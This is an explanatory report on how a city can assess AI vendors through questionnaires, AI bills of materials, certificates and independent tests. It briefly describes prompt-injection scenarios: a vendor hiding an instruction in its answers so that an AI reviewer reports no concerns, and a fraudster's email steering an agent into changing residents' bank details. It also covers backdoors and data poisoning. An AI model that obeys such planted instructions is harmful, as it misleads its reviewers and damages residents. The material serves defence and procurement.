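EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, publishes the *Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit* (HECVAT), now at version 4.1.6. Colleges and their vendors can use it for free, but a city would need EDUCAUSE's permission. *HECVAT 4.0* (2025), a guide from SaltyCloud, which sells software for managing these assessments, counts 32 AI questions out of 321. Vendors see the AI questions only if their product uses AI or will do so within 12 months.

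A vendor then states whether its product uses machine learning, a language model or both, and receives the relevant questions. The vendor of product A would explain how it vets training data and guards against poisoning. The vendors of products B and C would describe the model's default privileges, the limits on its tools and any human approval of sensitive actions. Vendors have to explain a "no" as well as a "yes", so an honest vendor that lacks one safeguard can describe another.

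A vendor completes HECVAT once a year and can share it with any institution (EDUCAUSE, *HECVAT 4*, 2025). This saves work, but within that year the product may switch to a different model from the one the vendor described. Asking for new answers whenever the vendor changes the model would be safer.

Since 2004, makers of medical devices have used a common form, the Manufacturer Disclosure Statement for Medical Device Security (MDS2), to tell hospitals about security features such as passwords, encryption and updates. The 2019 edition has no section on AI. The form's long use suggests that an industry can sustain a common disclosure, but it doesn't show that the form led hospitals to buy safer devices.

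| Form | Version | Questions on AI | Usual type of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | 2026 edition | One of 21 subject areas | Includes yes or no |
| AI-CAIQ | 1.1 | All 320 are for AI products, but many cover general security | Self-assessment with a justification |
| HECVAT | 4.1.6 | 32 of 321 | Yes or no, with an explanation |
| MDS2 | 2019 edition | No AI section | Yes, no, not applicable or a note |
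| GovAI FactSheet | First published in 2024 | All 23 | Free text |

### Reading hundreds of answers

If a reviewer spends two minutes on each of 320 answers, one vendor takes nearly 11 hours and four bidders take about 43. According to the notice for EDUCAUSE's webinar *Using AI to Analyze and Evaluate the HECVAT* (2026), reviews can require significant time and expertise, and security staff have begun exploring whether generative AI could help. If they use it, a dishonest vendor could hide an instruction in its answers telling the model to report no concerns.

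A total score is another shortcut, and it can mislead. Suppose one vendor of an email agent gives the preferred answer to 304 of 320 questions (95%), and a competitor does so for 288 (90%). If the first vendor's 16 failures include letting the agent change bank details without approval, while the competitor's 32 mostly concern overdue policy reviews, the city should prefer the competitor. HECVAT lets a college mark certain questions as "non-negotiable" and view them together, which would reveal a serious failure like this if the college knew which questions to mark.

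### How vendors complete the GovAI FactSheet

The GovAI Coalition exists because vendors were reluctant to answer questions. The City of San José's *Government AI Coalition* recounts that companies hesitated when city staff asked about privacy and data use, and that staff found other agencies had the same trouble. About 50 agencies held a first meeting in November 2023, and the coalition published its FactSheet in March 2024. By August 2025 the coalition had more than 850 member agencies.

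For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, mostly from Carnegie Mellon University, collected 39 FactSheets completed by vendors, each with answers to 23 open questions. Two researchers independently scored the answers with a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, and then settled their disagreements. They gave a 1 for little or no relevant information, a 2 for partial disclosure and a 3 for substantive disclosure. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

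Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 FactSheets receiving the top score. On training data, 22 received the lowest score and 10 the middle score. One vendor wrote only that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods", and another that it had used "tens of thousands of images".

The answers on performance also gave little detail. Twenty-one FactSheets reported no results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure of performance without giving a number. One vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" but did not describe the test. None of the evaluations used a publicly available dataset, so buyers could not easily compare them. Several vendors answered with business benefits instead, such as cutting the time it takes to write a report by 70 to 90 percent.

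The interviews help explain this. Agencies and vendors wanted the FactSheet to advertise the product, help officials judge its quality and begin a working relationship. The coalition keeps a searchable registry of completed FactSheets, so a customer may first learn of a product from its FactSheet, and one vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. Some officials also cared more about whether a product solved their problem than about how it worked.

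Vendors must submit a FactSheet to join the coalition. The coalition's review focuses on whether the FactSheet is complete, rather than on its accuracy or technical quality, so vendors have a much stronger incentive to answer every question than to answer well.

### Why vendors hold back

Vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that they assumed anything they wrote to a government might become public. "Everything's FOIAed," one said, referring to freedom of information requests, which competitors can make as well as journalists. Small firms without lawyers were particularly worried. Vendors also regarded their prompts and methods of adapting a model as trade secrets. One called its methods "our edge" and would not put them on the form.

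Other vendors did not have the information, such as how their model's developer had licensed its training data. Some vendors used the FactSheet to mark the limits of their responsibility, describing themselves as integrators rather than creators of AI.

A vendor may leave a question on the FactSheet unanswered because the answer is confidential or because it doesn't know the answer. A promise of confidentiality can help only in the first case. The buyer may not be able to tell which case applies, so it can't safely treat a missing answer as a sign of a problem. A form could separate the cases by offering several ways to decline a question: "we have not tested this", "the developer has not told us", "confidential, but you may inspect it" and "does not apply, because...". A vendor that falsely chose the second would risk being caught, since the buyer could ask the developer.

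Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the FactSheet works better as the start of a conversation than as an assessment. Officials can use even a vague answer to decide what to ask next. When a vendor writes that it manages bias through mandatory human review, for example, the agency can ask what the reviewers do. A privacy specialist recalled one vendor that had answered as well as it could because it trusted the agency not to treat the exercise as a "gotcha". The researchers want agencies to add audits, trials or tests of their own, and advise the coalition not to base its quality certification on FactSheets alone.

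This is sensible advice for San José, which has its own AI and privacy team. Good questions on the form would help a small city more than advice to keep talking, because it has fewer people to talk with vendors, and what it learns won't reach the next buyer unless someone writes it down.

The study's results probably make the market look better than it is, because all its vendors had chosen to take part in a transparency scheme. The researchers judged how informative the answers were, not whether they were true. All 39 vendors answered open questions, largely by choice, and expected outsiders to see the result. With no other form for comparison, the study can't show which of those conditions did the most to make the answers vague. The researchers call for studies comparing different ways of asking.

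### What carries over to security

The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* covers transparency broadly but has no question about attacks. Under "Robustness", vendors explain how the system handles outliers. Under "Data Protection", they list the frameworks they comply with and the certificates they hold.

An earlier version, the GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, includes a sample that IBM originally wrote for a sound classifier. Its answer on robustness leaves out outliers and reports results for an evasion attack called HopSkipJump. It states that the classifier is not robust and gives a table of figures, such as 887.0 at the fifth percentile. This is far more candid than most of the real answers in the study, but a procurement officer could not tell from it what an attacker would gain or how much effort the attack would take.

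The study did not score security, so its figures can't be used to predict how many vendors would answer questions about prompt injection. Vendors' reasons for caution would still apply, and they would probably fear publicity more, because attackers can also read a public registry. Vendors would also lack some information about the underlying model, but they should be able to answer questions about their own software.

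More than half the vendors gave no results when asked directly in the FactSheet for their current level of performance. The city therefore shouldn't expect many to volunteer how often attacks succeed in reply to a general question about security.

### Open or closed questions

Answers to closed questions, which offer a fixed set of choices, are quick to compare and leave little room for advertising. They also leave out a lot, such as how much testing supports a "yes". Open questions let a vendor explain an unusual design, but the FactSheets show how easily a vendor can write a paragraph that discloses nothing.

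Some buyers combine the two. The American Civil Liberties Union sends its suppliers a *Generative AI Vendor Questionnaire* (2025) with columns for yes, no and not applicable, a space for comments and a request for the evidence behind each answer. GovRAMP, which reviews cloud products for American state and local governments, keeps answers in its *AI Self-Reporting Addendum* under 500 characters, or about 80 words. That leaves a vendor room to name the control that stops an agent from changing a record, but little room for marketing and probably not enough to explain how it tested the control. GovRAMP describes the form as a first step rather than a full procurement tool.

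Number fields are a useful third option. A vendor that has to enter the attempts, successes, product version and test date in separate boxes can't answer with "high accuracy", and a missing number is obvious. The city could use fixed choices for simple facts, such as whether the vendor keeps data after the contract ends, number fields for test results, and open questions only for how a protection works.

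### Public or confidential answers

A public registry lets small cities read answers that larger ones obtained, and a false claim is riskier for a vendor when former customers can see it. But the FactSheet study suggests that vendors write less when they expect competitors to read their answers. EDUCAUSE closed its shared index of completed HECVAT questionnaires in July 2025, and colleges now get them directly from vendors. SaltyCloud lists the removal of outdated assessments as a benefit.

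The city could publish the form's answers about what each product can do, because residents have a reasonable interest in them, and put test reports and unfixed weaknesses in a confidential annex.

A public body can't promise vendors complete secrecy, because public records law may require it to release what it holds. Many such laws protect trade secrets, but vendors may not know what that protection covers. If the public body tells them before they bid which parts of their answers it expects to publish and how it handles requests for the rest, they have less reason to assume everything will be made public and leave answers blank.

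### Attaching evidence

Asking for evidence makes it harder for vendors to give an empty answer, but they may respond by attaching hundreds of pages. American insurance regulators ran into a similar problem when 12 states began testing a set of questions about insurers' use of AI in March 2026. After feedback from the pilot, NAIC, the regulators' national association, revised the questions and added a request to the checklist version for the name and page number of the relevant document. A regulator has more power over companies than a buyer does, but a city could easily copy the idea.

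GovRAMP's *Asking Your Providers About AI* (2026) goes further and suggests collecting four existing documents instead of sending another form: a model card, a completed GovAI FactSheet, an ISO 42001 certificate and a document showing how the vendor follows NIST's framework for managing AI risk. This spares the vendor work. However, the certificate and the NIST document mainly concern management, the FactSheet doesn't cover attacks, and the model card may describe the model without the vendor's additions. The vendor of product C could therefore supply all four without reporting any attempt to deceive its agent.

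Evidence also takes time to read, so the city should require it only for answers that could change its decision. For product B, these include the answer on file permissions but probably not the one on staff training.

### Standard entries for widely used models

Several of Kuehnert and colleagues' interviewees wanted ready-made choices for common models, since "everyone is using GPT". If 40 vendors build on the same model and each spends five hours describing it, they spend 200 hours writing 40 different accounts of the same facts. A shared entry might take 20 hours to write, and officials would only have to learn to read it once.

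Large suppliers already do something similar for themselves. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has offered customers approved answers to earlier versions of HECVAT on request. For a language model, the developer could write the entry, or a buyers' group could compile it from the system card. The entry would give the exact model version, published prompt injection results with the conditions of each test, how long the developer keeps customers' text, and the date of the last check.

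A vendor may select the entry and provide no further information, even though the published results may no longer describe its product after its own changes. The vendor should therefore also state which version it uses, what it has changed and how it tested the complete product. Each entry also needs an expiry date, or it will become as outdated as the old assessments in HECVAT's shared index.

### Rewriting a weak question

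The FactSheet's data protection item begins with "List data protection frameworks you comply with", followed by a request for certifications. The vendor of product B might reply as follows (this answer and the next are invented).

"We take data protection extremely seriously. Our platform has a SOC 2 report, follows the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and encrypts all data. Strong access controls and a human in the loop ensure that employees see only appropriate information."

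This fully answers the original question, and all of it may be true except the last sentence. Many buyers value SOC 2, an auditor's report on a service company's controls, but the city wants to know whether a clerk could use the assistant to read a colleague's disciplinary file. The "human in the loop" claim is especially unconvincing because the assistant shows text to the clerk immediately, before anyone can approve it. Purdue University's *AI Use Case Vendor Questionnaire* (2026) warns vendors about this phrase and tells them to back it with a specific role, control or piece of evidence.

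The city could instead write:

"When an employee asks a question, what decides which files the model can read? Which component enforces this, and how soon does it reflect a change in someone's permissions? How many times did you try to obtain text from a forbidden file, how many attempts succeeded, and which version of the product did you test? Who else receives the text, and how long do they keep it? Which document and page support each answer?"

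A good answer might be:

"Our search service checks the employee's permissions before it sends any text to the model. It uses a copy of the city's permission list that it updates every 15 minutes. In October our staff made 1,000 attempts against version 4.2, and five succeeded. In all five, the employee had lost access to the file less than 15 minutes earlier (test report, page 6). The model's developer receives the question and the retrieved text and keeps both for 30 days (data agreement, page 3). We have not tested files that contain hidden instructions."

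The second vendor has admitted that its product has a flaw and an untested risk, and that a copy of the city's text is stored on another company's servers. Marking it down for these admissions would be a mistake, because they give the city something to act on. When an employee leaves or changes jobs, the city can suspend their access to the assistant for 15 minutes while the list updates. The city can also ask for a test with hidden instructions before signing.

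GovRAMP advises buyers to bring in an engineer who knows how the product works, rather than a sales contact. The city could ask that engineer whether the search service can check the original permission list each time instead of a copy. Checking the original would close the 15-minute gap.

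## Listing the components: bills of materials for AI

A year after the city buys product B, someone may discover a serious flaw in a library, dataset or model. The city will want to know quickly whether any of its products contain the flawed component. A buyer can check this in a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists a program's components. Governments and industry groups are now extending the idea to AI.

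### How a buyer uses the list

Programmers build most software from existing components, which often contain further components. In December 2021, the disclosure of a flaw named Log4Shell showed how little buyers knew about the components in their software. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026) reports that the flaw was hidden in more than 10 million software projects. An organisation without component lists had to ask each supplier or search its own systems to find out whether it was affected.

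With an SBOM for each product, the city's security tool can search for the flawed component and version. If it finds a match, the city checks whether the vendor has published an advisory, because a product can contain a flawed component without being open to attack. The Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) is a common format for these advisories. The city then installs a fix, restricts the product or does nothing. If the search finds no match, the city can stop there only if the SBOM is complete.

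In July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner agencies updated the standard contents of a software bill of materials (SBOM). CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) replaces a 2021 version that covered only top-level components. It covers every component, including those inside other components, and has 17 data fields instead of seven. One of the new fields is a hash, a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing the file changes the hash, so a buyer can check that its copy matches the one listed.

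The vendor should also produce a new SBOM for every release and, where information is missing, state whether it doesn't know the information or is withholding it. CISA concedes that cloud software may change too often for an SBOM per release, since a stream of new lists could overwhelm both supplier and customer.

### What AI adds

An AI product is software, so it needs an ordinary SBOM, but much of its behaviour comes from its models and data. The city can't rely on the CVE catalogue to warn it about problems with either. A bill of materials for AI (AIBOM) becomes useful when someone names a suspect model or dataset.

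Suppose researchers find a backdoor in a popular free model. A vendor may be selling a fine-tuned version under a new name, and the backdoor may have survived the fine-tuning. The city would find the connection only if the AIBOM listed the earlier models that the vendor's model came from.

For product A, the record of training data matters more. Investigators might uncover a fraud ring whose false claims the city had accepted as honest two years earlier. A dated record of each year's training data would show which versions of the fraud model were trained on those claims, and the vendor could retrain the model without them.

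*TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) proposes signed hashes for datasets, code and models, partly to detect poisoning. These would reveal changes made after signing, but not poison that was already there. A hash would not have exposed the false claims, because they were in the data before the vendor computed it.

### The G7's minimum elements

*Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements* sets out seven clusters of information to add to an ordinary SBOM. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, which brings together the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries, developed it with the European Commission and published it in May 2026.

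| Cluster | Elements | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who made the list, when and with which tool |
| System | 9 | Components, data flows, use of data and intended application |
| Models | 13 | Identity, producer, hash, training methods and licence |
| Datasets | 10 | Identity, provenance, sensitivity and licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Supporting software and hardware |
| Security | 4 | Controls, certifications, security contacts and known vulnerabilities |
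| Performance indicators | 2 | Security metrics and operating figures such as uptime |

These add up to 50 elements, although Friedman and Leiserson count 48. Some would be very useful to the city. Under "system data flow", the vendor of product B would show that employees' questions and the retrieved text go to the model developer. Under "system data usage", it could say whether the developer uses that text to improve its model.

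The security elements are defined much more loosely. "Security controls" can include encryption, locked doors, prompt injection filters or administrative measures. "Security metrics" can include a measure of robustness, but the group doesn't specify a test for it.

The whole list is voluntary, and a vendor can mark a model's version or hash as unknown and still follow the guidance. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a law firm's note, suggests that using the list could help companies meet some of their obligations under the EU AI Act. That would give vendors who sell in Europe a reason to adopt it.

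### A shorter list

In a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, Friedman and Leiserson argue that the G7 group's list can hardly serve as a minimum standard when it is labelled "not mandatory". They contrast it with the 2021 SBOM elements, which the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) presented as the necessary baseline. They also object that the G7 group did not base its list on broad consultation.

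The objection to open-ended fields, such as "security controls", seems the strongest. CISA's updated SBOM elements don't create legal requirements either, but a buyer can ask for them and check whether a component's version is listed. There is no similar way to check whether a description of security controls is complete.

The paper's own starting list has nine fields for each model and nine for each dataset. Seven fields are common to both: name, version, licence, direct supplier, original creator, supporting documents and an integrity reference such as a hash. The other two are identifiers and lineage for models, and location and a sensitivity label for datasets.

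They consider several other fields valuable but not ready to be broadly required. One is a dataset's country of origin, which is hard to state when the data comes from many countries. Another is a dataset's processing history, for which the industry has no settled definitions.

For a product with one model and two datasets, the shorter list has six fewer entries for those components than the G7's. It drops another 17 by leaving out the clusters on the system, infrastructure, security and performance, although the ordinary SBOM that Friedman and Leiserson also require would restore a few of these. The city would lose the data flow field, which it needs, but it can ask about data flows, tests and controls in its questionnaire, where a vendor has room to explain them. It can then limit the AIBOM to facts that a computer can search.

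Friedman and Leiserson expect many fields on data origin and lineage to remain empty for the most widely used models, because large developers treat this information as a trade secret. They would keep the fields anyway and have vendors record each gap as a "known unknown". Visible gaps and pressure from buyers might gradually make developers more open. In July CISA dropped the term "known unknown" because it didn't show whether a vendor lacked a fact or was withholding it.

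### Consensus and a deadline

An agreed list is of little use if vendors ignore it. Friedman and Leiserson think that without a requirement, a consensus process could drag on and look like an academic exercise. But if governments demanded AIBOMs before agreeing on their contents, vendors would have to present similar data differently to each customer, and might unite against the requirement instead of helping to improve it.

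Another option is to require vendors only to keep an internal inventory. This could start immediately, and the payment card industry already requires an inventory of software components. However, customers would have to take the vendor's word that its records were adequate, and ask the vendor again each time a new threat appeared.

The proposal begins with the internal inventory while developers, buyers, researchers and officials agree on an AIBOM, and then requires the AIBOM itself. The model legislation allows 540 days to settle the minimum elements and another 180 to update the procurement rules, almost two years in total. Vendors' experience of keeping inventories would help the working group choose practical fields.

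The history of SBOMs gives this plan some support. Zhang and colleagues trace NTIA's work on them to 2018. In May 2021 a US executive order called for SBOMs for software sold to federal agencies, and NTIA published its minimum elements two months later. But this is one case, and NTIA's consultation overlapped with the order, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

AI also changes a lot in two years, so a list that the group began writing now could be out of date before any vendor had to use it. The rules should therefore refer to the latest edition of the list instead of fixing the fields in law. Friedman and Leiserson recommend this too.

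### An entry for product B

The vendor of product B might supply the following invented entry, which uses a selection of Friedman and Leiserson's fields.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product and date of list | Document assistant 4.2, 1 December 2026 |
| Model name and version | Model X, release of 12 August 2026 |
| Model creator and supplier | Company X, which trained the model and hosts it |
| Model lineage | Company X's own base model; we have not trained it further |
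| Model integrity reference | **Unknown to us.** Company X runs the model on its own servers and has not given us a hash |
| Model documentation | Company X's system card, copy saved on 1 December |
| Training data origin | **Unknown to us.** Company X withholds it, apart from a public summary |
| Retrieval dataset | The city's document store, which our search service re-indexes every night |
| Retrieval data supplier and sensitivity | The city; includes personnel files and legal advice |
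| Other software | See the attached SBOM |

If Company X announces a weakness in its August release, the city will know at once that product B is affected. The city can also use the two unknown fields to decide what to ask. Without a hash, neither the city nor the vendor can confirm that Company X is still running the same model, so the city could ask the vendor whether it can lock the version it uses and whether Company X gives notice before changing it.

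Information about where the training data came from is harder to obtain. Friedman and Leiserson suggest that a buyer with a specific concern ask for an attestation or an outside assessment instead of full details. For example, if researchers found that a public dataset had been poisoned, the city could ask Company X for a signed statement on whether it had used that dataset. Company X could answer without revealing its other sources.

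The entry identifies the search service and the sensitive files, but it doesn't show whether a clerk could read a file they aren't authorised to see. The city still needs the vendor's test results to find that out.

### What the list misses for product C

Product C is harder to describe because its tools and data change while it runs. Suppose that on Monday the vendor lists the agent's model and its connections to the mailbox and the records database. On Wednesday the integrator adds an outside service that checks addresses, using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common method of connecting models to tools. On Thursday the outside company changes the text its service sends to the model, and on Friday a fraudster emails the benefits office.

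The list was accurate on Monday, but by Friday it omits a service that can influence the agent. The vendor made none of these changes and may not know about them. The fraudster's email would not appear even on an updated list, because it is an input rather than a component. Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge this limit and note that some agents are created for a single task, act on delegated authority and then disappear.

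The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's format includes connections to outside services under data flow, so an updated list in that format would show the address checker. The group considered adding a field for how much a system decides by itself but left it out, partly because countries may deal with autonomy through safety rules. Products B and C could therefore have identical entries for the same model, although only product C can change a resident's record.

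Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, argue that the list must follow a product while it runs, tracking retrained models, calls to outside software and agents' decisions. They built a system that records a model before it loads, while it runs and after it finishes, and checks its software against databases of known flaws. They report that 96.2% of the vulnerability matches it made were correct. However, they tested it in a simulated research environment on a model that predicts cancer outcomes, which is more like product A than like an agent that reads strangers' emails.

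Safronov and colleagues propose checking a product's code, model weights and configuration against signed records while the product runs. They criticise current formats for recording only static dependencies, though they are promoting a rival format. Their check could detect if someone replaced product C's model, but not if someone sent it a deceptive email, because the email changes none of the signed files.

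The city should therefore have the integrator keep a list of product C's tools, services and permissions and update it with every change, since the integrator controls the connections. A log of what the agent read and did would help the city investigate an incident, but neither the list nor the log would stop Friday's email from causing harm.

### SPDX and CycloneDX

Vendors mostly exchange SBOMs in two open, machine-readable formats. The first version of the Software Package Data Exchange (SPDX), now a Linux Foundation project, appeared in 2011, when companies mainly wanted to track software licences. OWASP released CycloneDX in 2018 to help find vulnerable components. Both are now international standards and can describe models and datasets. CISA advises organisations to accept any widely used format that works with other tools, so the city does not need to choose one for its vendors.

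*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how volunteers extended SPDX to AI. By May 2024 the group had held 82 meetings with 92 participants. They considered 103 fields, kept 36 and made 11 of those compulsory. Early drafts that tried to capture everything met resistance because most organisations don't keep such detailed records. The group also replaced free text with structured entries in the fields for energy use and performance measures, after someone at a conference asked whether users could search those fields. The group's experience supports Friedman and Leiserson's case for a short list with well-defined fields.

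The volunteers' format, SPDX, could represent 13 of the 14 pieces of information they examined in the EU AI Act's registration rules. It also had fields for everything on a large multinational software company's internal ethics and legal checklists. These results show that vendors could record the information in SPDX, but not that they would have it or be willing to share it.

In a more practical test at the same company, however, automatic tools could fill only 40% of the fields for models the company had obtained from others. Someone would have to research the rest or mark them as unknown. Public documentation often won't help. Rajbahadur and colleagues cite findings that more than 60% of models on Hugging Face lack a complete model card. An engineer at a start-up told them that start-ups usually give documentation low priority, and that the engineer then spends a lot of time explaining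 what nobody wrote down.

### Can the city trust the list?

SBOMs have become common in official rules. Friedman and Leiserson cite a tracker that listed 88 related standards and regulations in June 2026. They also know of more than one major contractor that claims to produce AIBOMs internally, but say AIBOMs are still at an early stage of practical use. None of this measures how many buyers receive or use a list. Rajbahadur and colleagues cite research in which SBOMs shortened the time to fix vulnerabilities, and add that the benefit depends heavily on the quality of the tools and data.

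Opinions differ on how accurate software bills of materials (SBOMs) are. The 2021 SBOM guidance included a request that recipients tolerate mistakes. CISA dropped this request in 2026 because it thinks better tools now allow buyers to expect accurate data, but it gives no error rate. Radanliev and colleagues cite studies in which different tools produced different SBOMs from the same software, so at least one SBOM in each comparison must have been wrong or incomplete.

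Even a small gap in an SBOM can matter. Suppose product B has 400 software components and its SBOM omits 5% of them. If researchers find flaws in ten of the 400 over a year, and every component is equally likely to have one, there is about a 40% chance that the SBOM omits at least one of the ten and the city wrongly concludes that a flaw didn't affect it. The city can accept that risk for most flaws, but after a discovery as serious as Log4Shell it should ask the vendor directly, even if its search of the SBOM finds nothing.

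## Checking the answers and comparing offers

A vendor can unknowingly leave a component off its list or overstate its tests. The city therefore needs evidence that doesn't depend on the vendor's answers, and it has to decide how much of that evidence is worth paying for.

### From the vendor's word to the city's own trial

Suppose the vendor of product C writes that no email can make its agent change a resident's bank details without an employee's approval. The table lists the kinds of evidence the city could have for this claim, from weakest to strongest.

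| Evidence | What someone examines | Who examines it | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor's word | Nothing beyond the answer itself | Nobody else | The vendor |
| Signed attestation | Whatever the signatory looked at before signing | An officer of the vendor | The vendor |
| Certificate of process | Policies, controls and records | An accountant or certification body | The vendor |
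| Independent test | The product under attack | An outside tester | The vendor, or sometimes the buyer |
| Buyer's own trial | The product with the buyer's settings and permissions | The buyer's staff or a contractor | The buyer |

An officer who has to sign an attestation, such as the one US agencies have used for software, has a reason to ask the engineers first.

The order would change for other claims. If the vendor says that it removes former employees' accounts within a day, an auditor could check this against the personnel records in an afternoon, but the city could not test it by attacking the agent, even for a month.

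Vendors pay for most of this evidence and usually choose who produces it, as they do under the Common Criteria and much as companies choose and pay their financial auditors.

### What the certificates cover

A Type 1 SOC 2 report gives an accountant's opinion on whether a service company's controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. The vendor decides which system the report covers, so a report on its hosting platform may not cover the agent the vendor launched last spring. The city should therefore read the report's description of the system before the opinion.

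To certify a company under ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, a certification body checks that the company assigns responsibility for its AI, assesses the risks, sets policies and reviews how well they work. Two certified companies can still reach opposite decisions about the same risk. One could decide, and fully document, that instructing the model to protect residents' bank details is enough, while the other has the database enforce that protection.

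At the first level of the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI programme, a vendor publishes its own answers to the AI-CAIQ questionnaire. A higher level adds outside certification to ISO/IEC 42001. A vendor that writes "STAR for AI" on its bid may therefore have had no outside check, so the city should ask which level the vendor has reached.

An auditor can issue any of these documents without sending the agent a single deceptive email.

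### Do certificates track real security?

The best evidence would show whether certified AI vendors suffer fewer successful attacks than uncertified ones. ISO/IEC 42001 dates from December 2023 and STAR for AI is newer, so neither has much of a track record. The older schemes for ordinary software are a discouraging precedent, because the worst of them did worse than choosing at random.

Researchers have also looked for gaps in the frameworks that companies cite as evidence of good practice. In *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues (2025) examined three of them line by line: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a British toolkit on AI and data protection, and ALTAI, the EU's checklist for trustworthy AI. Five researchers noted every recommendation that could weaken security if a company followed it as written, and their assessments agreed closely. Four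 industry experts then reviewed a sample weighted towards the most serious concerns, and a finding was kept only if at least three of them supported it.

The team found 136 concerns, many of which involved vague or optional advice. The British toolkit, for example, suggests but doesn't require that companies map where their data goes, and it calls for "appropriate" technical measures against bias without describing any.

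The study's headline percentages deserve less trust than its examples. According to the abstract, NIST's framework leaves 69% of the risks unaddressed, and 80% of the toolkit's high-risk concerns remain unresolved. Madhavan and colleagues count every concern they rated high or extremely high as unaddressed, then divide by the total number of concerns. A framework with a single concern, rated high, would therefore count as 100% unaddressed. Applying this formula to the paper's table of concerns also gives lower figures, 61% for NIST and 63% for the toolkit. The paper attributes the same 28 concerns to NIST in the table and to ALTAI in the text.

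The study covers documents, not the companies that use them, and none of its three frameworks is a certificate. The researchers acknowledge that the toolkit and ALTAI were never meant to be security standards. For the city, the study does support the narrower point that the vendor of product B could be telling the truth when it writes that it "follows the NIST AI Risk Management Framework" and still have made very different security choices from another vendor that writes the same thing.

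### How much a certificate should change the city's mind

A certificate is useful to the extent that secure vendors are more likely to hold it than insecure ones. In an invented example, 600 of 1,000 vendors are secure enough for the city's purposes. Of those 600, 90% hold a certificate, as do 50% of the other 400.

Of the vendors with a certificate, 540 are then secure and 200 are insecure. If a bidder holds the certificate, the probability that it is secure rises from 60% to 540/740, or about 73%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 60/260, or about 23%. The certificate is therefore more useful for spotting doubtful vendors than for confirming good ones.

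Now suppose that an outside tester attacks each product, and 85% of the secure vendors and 15% of the insecure ones pass. Among the certificate holders, 459 secure vendors and 30 insecure ones pass, which raises the probability that a vendor is secure to 459/489, or about 94%.

| Certificate | Test | Vendors | Share that are secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Passed | 489 | 94% |
| Yes | Failed | 251 | 32% |
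| No | Passed | 81 | 63% |
| No | Failed | 179 | 5% |

The test counts for more than the certificate because it better separates secure vendors from insecure ones. A secure vendor is 5.7 times as likely as an insecure one to pass the test, but only 1.8 times as likely to hold the certificate. An uncertified vendor that passes is therefore much more likely to be secure than a certified one that fails.

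The 94% depends on the certificate and the test being independent, meaning that among equally secure vendors, those with a certificate are no more likely to pass the test. They might be more likely to pass if companies that have learned to satisfy auditors have also learned to satisfy testers. If 40% of the insecure certificate holders passed instead of 15%, the figure would drop to 85%. If the tester just read the audit report and agreed with it, the test would add no information and the figure would be 73% again.

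Vendors can also choose which results to show. An insecure vendor that hires three testers in turn has a 39% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.85³). If every vendor did this and showed the city only its best result, the probability that a vendor with both a certificate and a passed test is secure would fall from 94% to 87%. The city should ask for the results of every outside test in the past year, including the ones the vendor failed.

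A certificate can even be a sign that a bidder is less likely to be secure. If it were so expensive that only half of the secure vendors bought it, while 70% of the insecure ones did so to reassure customers, a bidder with the certificate would have a 52% chance of being secure, which is lower than before the city saw the certificate.

### Levels of assurance

"Independently tested" can mean that testers spent an afternoon with the public version of a product or months with its source code. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make this difference clear. The levels are meant for audits of developers whose models are no more than a year behind the best.

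At the lower levels, an auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mostly comment on one system. At higher levels, the auditor assumes less and examines the whole organisation. At the top level, the auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important. The first level matches the best current practice, and the proposal recommends it as a starting point for all such developers. At the second level, the auditor sees more confidential information and relies less on the company's statements. This level is a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

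Some signatories of the proposal work for organisations that do such assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and would gain work if buyers demanded them. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which represents leading developers, favours a more modest role for outside assessments, as a complement to a company's internal safety processes and not a replacement. Its members would have to pay for and submit to any more ambitious scheme.

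Auditors also need specific claims to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of verification has run ahead of the science, because AI companies don't make structured, standardised safety claims that can be shown to be true or false. She is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, which has no settled measurements. The city's questions are easier, because a tester can check whether an email changed a bank account and count how often that happens. A common form would also give testers the kind of claim that Cotra finds missing, one that specifies an attacker, a harmful result and a number of attempts. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise proposes that evaluators start from a developer's claims and try to verify or falsify them.

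Few of the city's vendors train leading models, so the four levels will rarely apply to them directly. But the city could borrow the idea by adding a column to its form where the vendor states who checked each answer and what access the checker had. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and want findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. For product C, a report on injection tests should lapse if the vendor changes the model or the integrator adds a tool that can alter records.

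### Evaluators inside the laboratories

For years, developers have let outsiders test their models, but have often required approval before the testers publish. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company reviewed and approved assessors' publications to protect confidential information and check the facts. It offered to pay all its assessors, whatever they found, and some declined.

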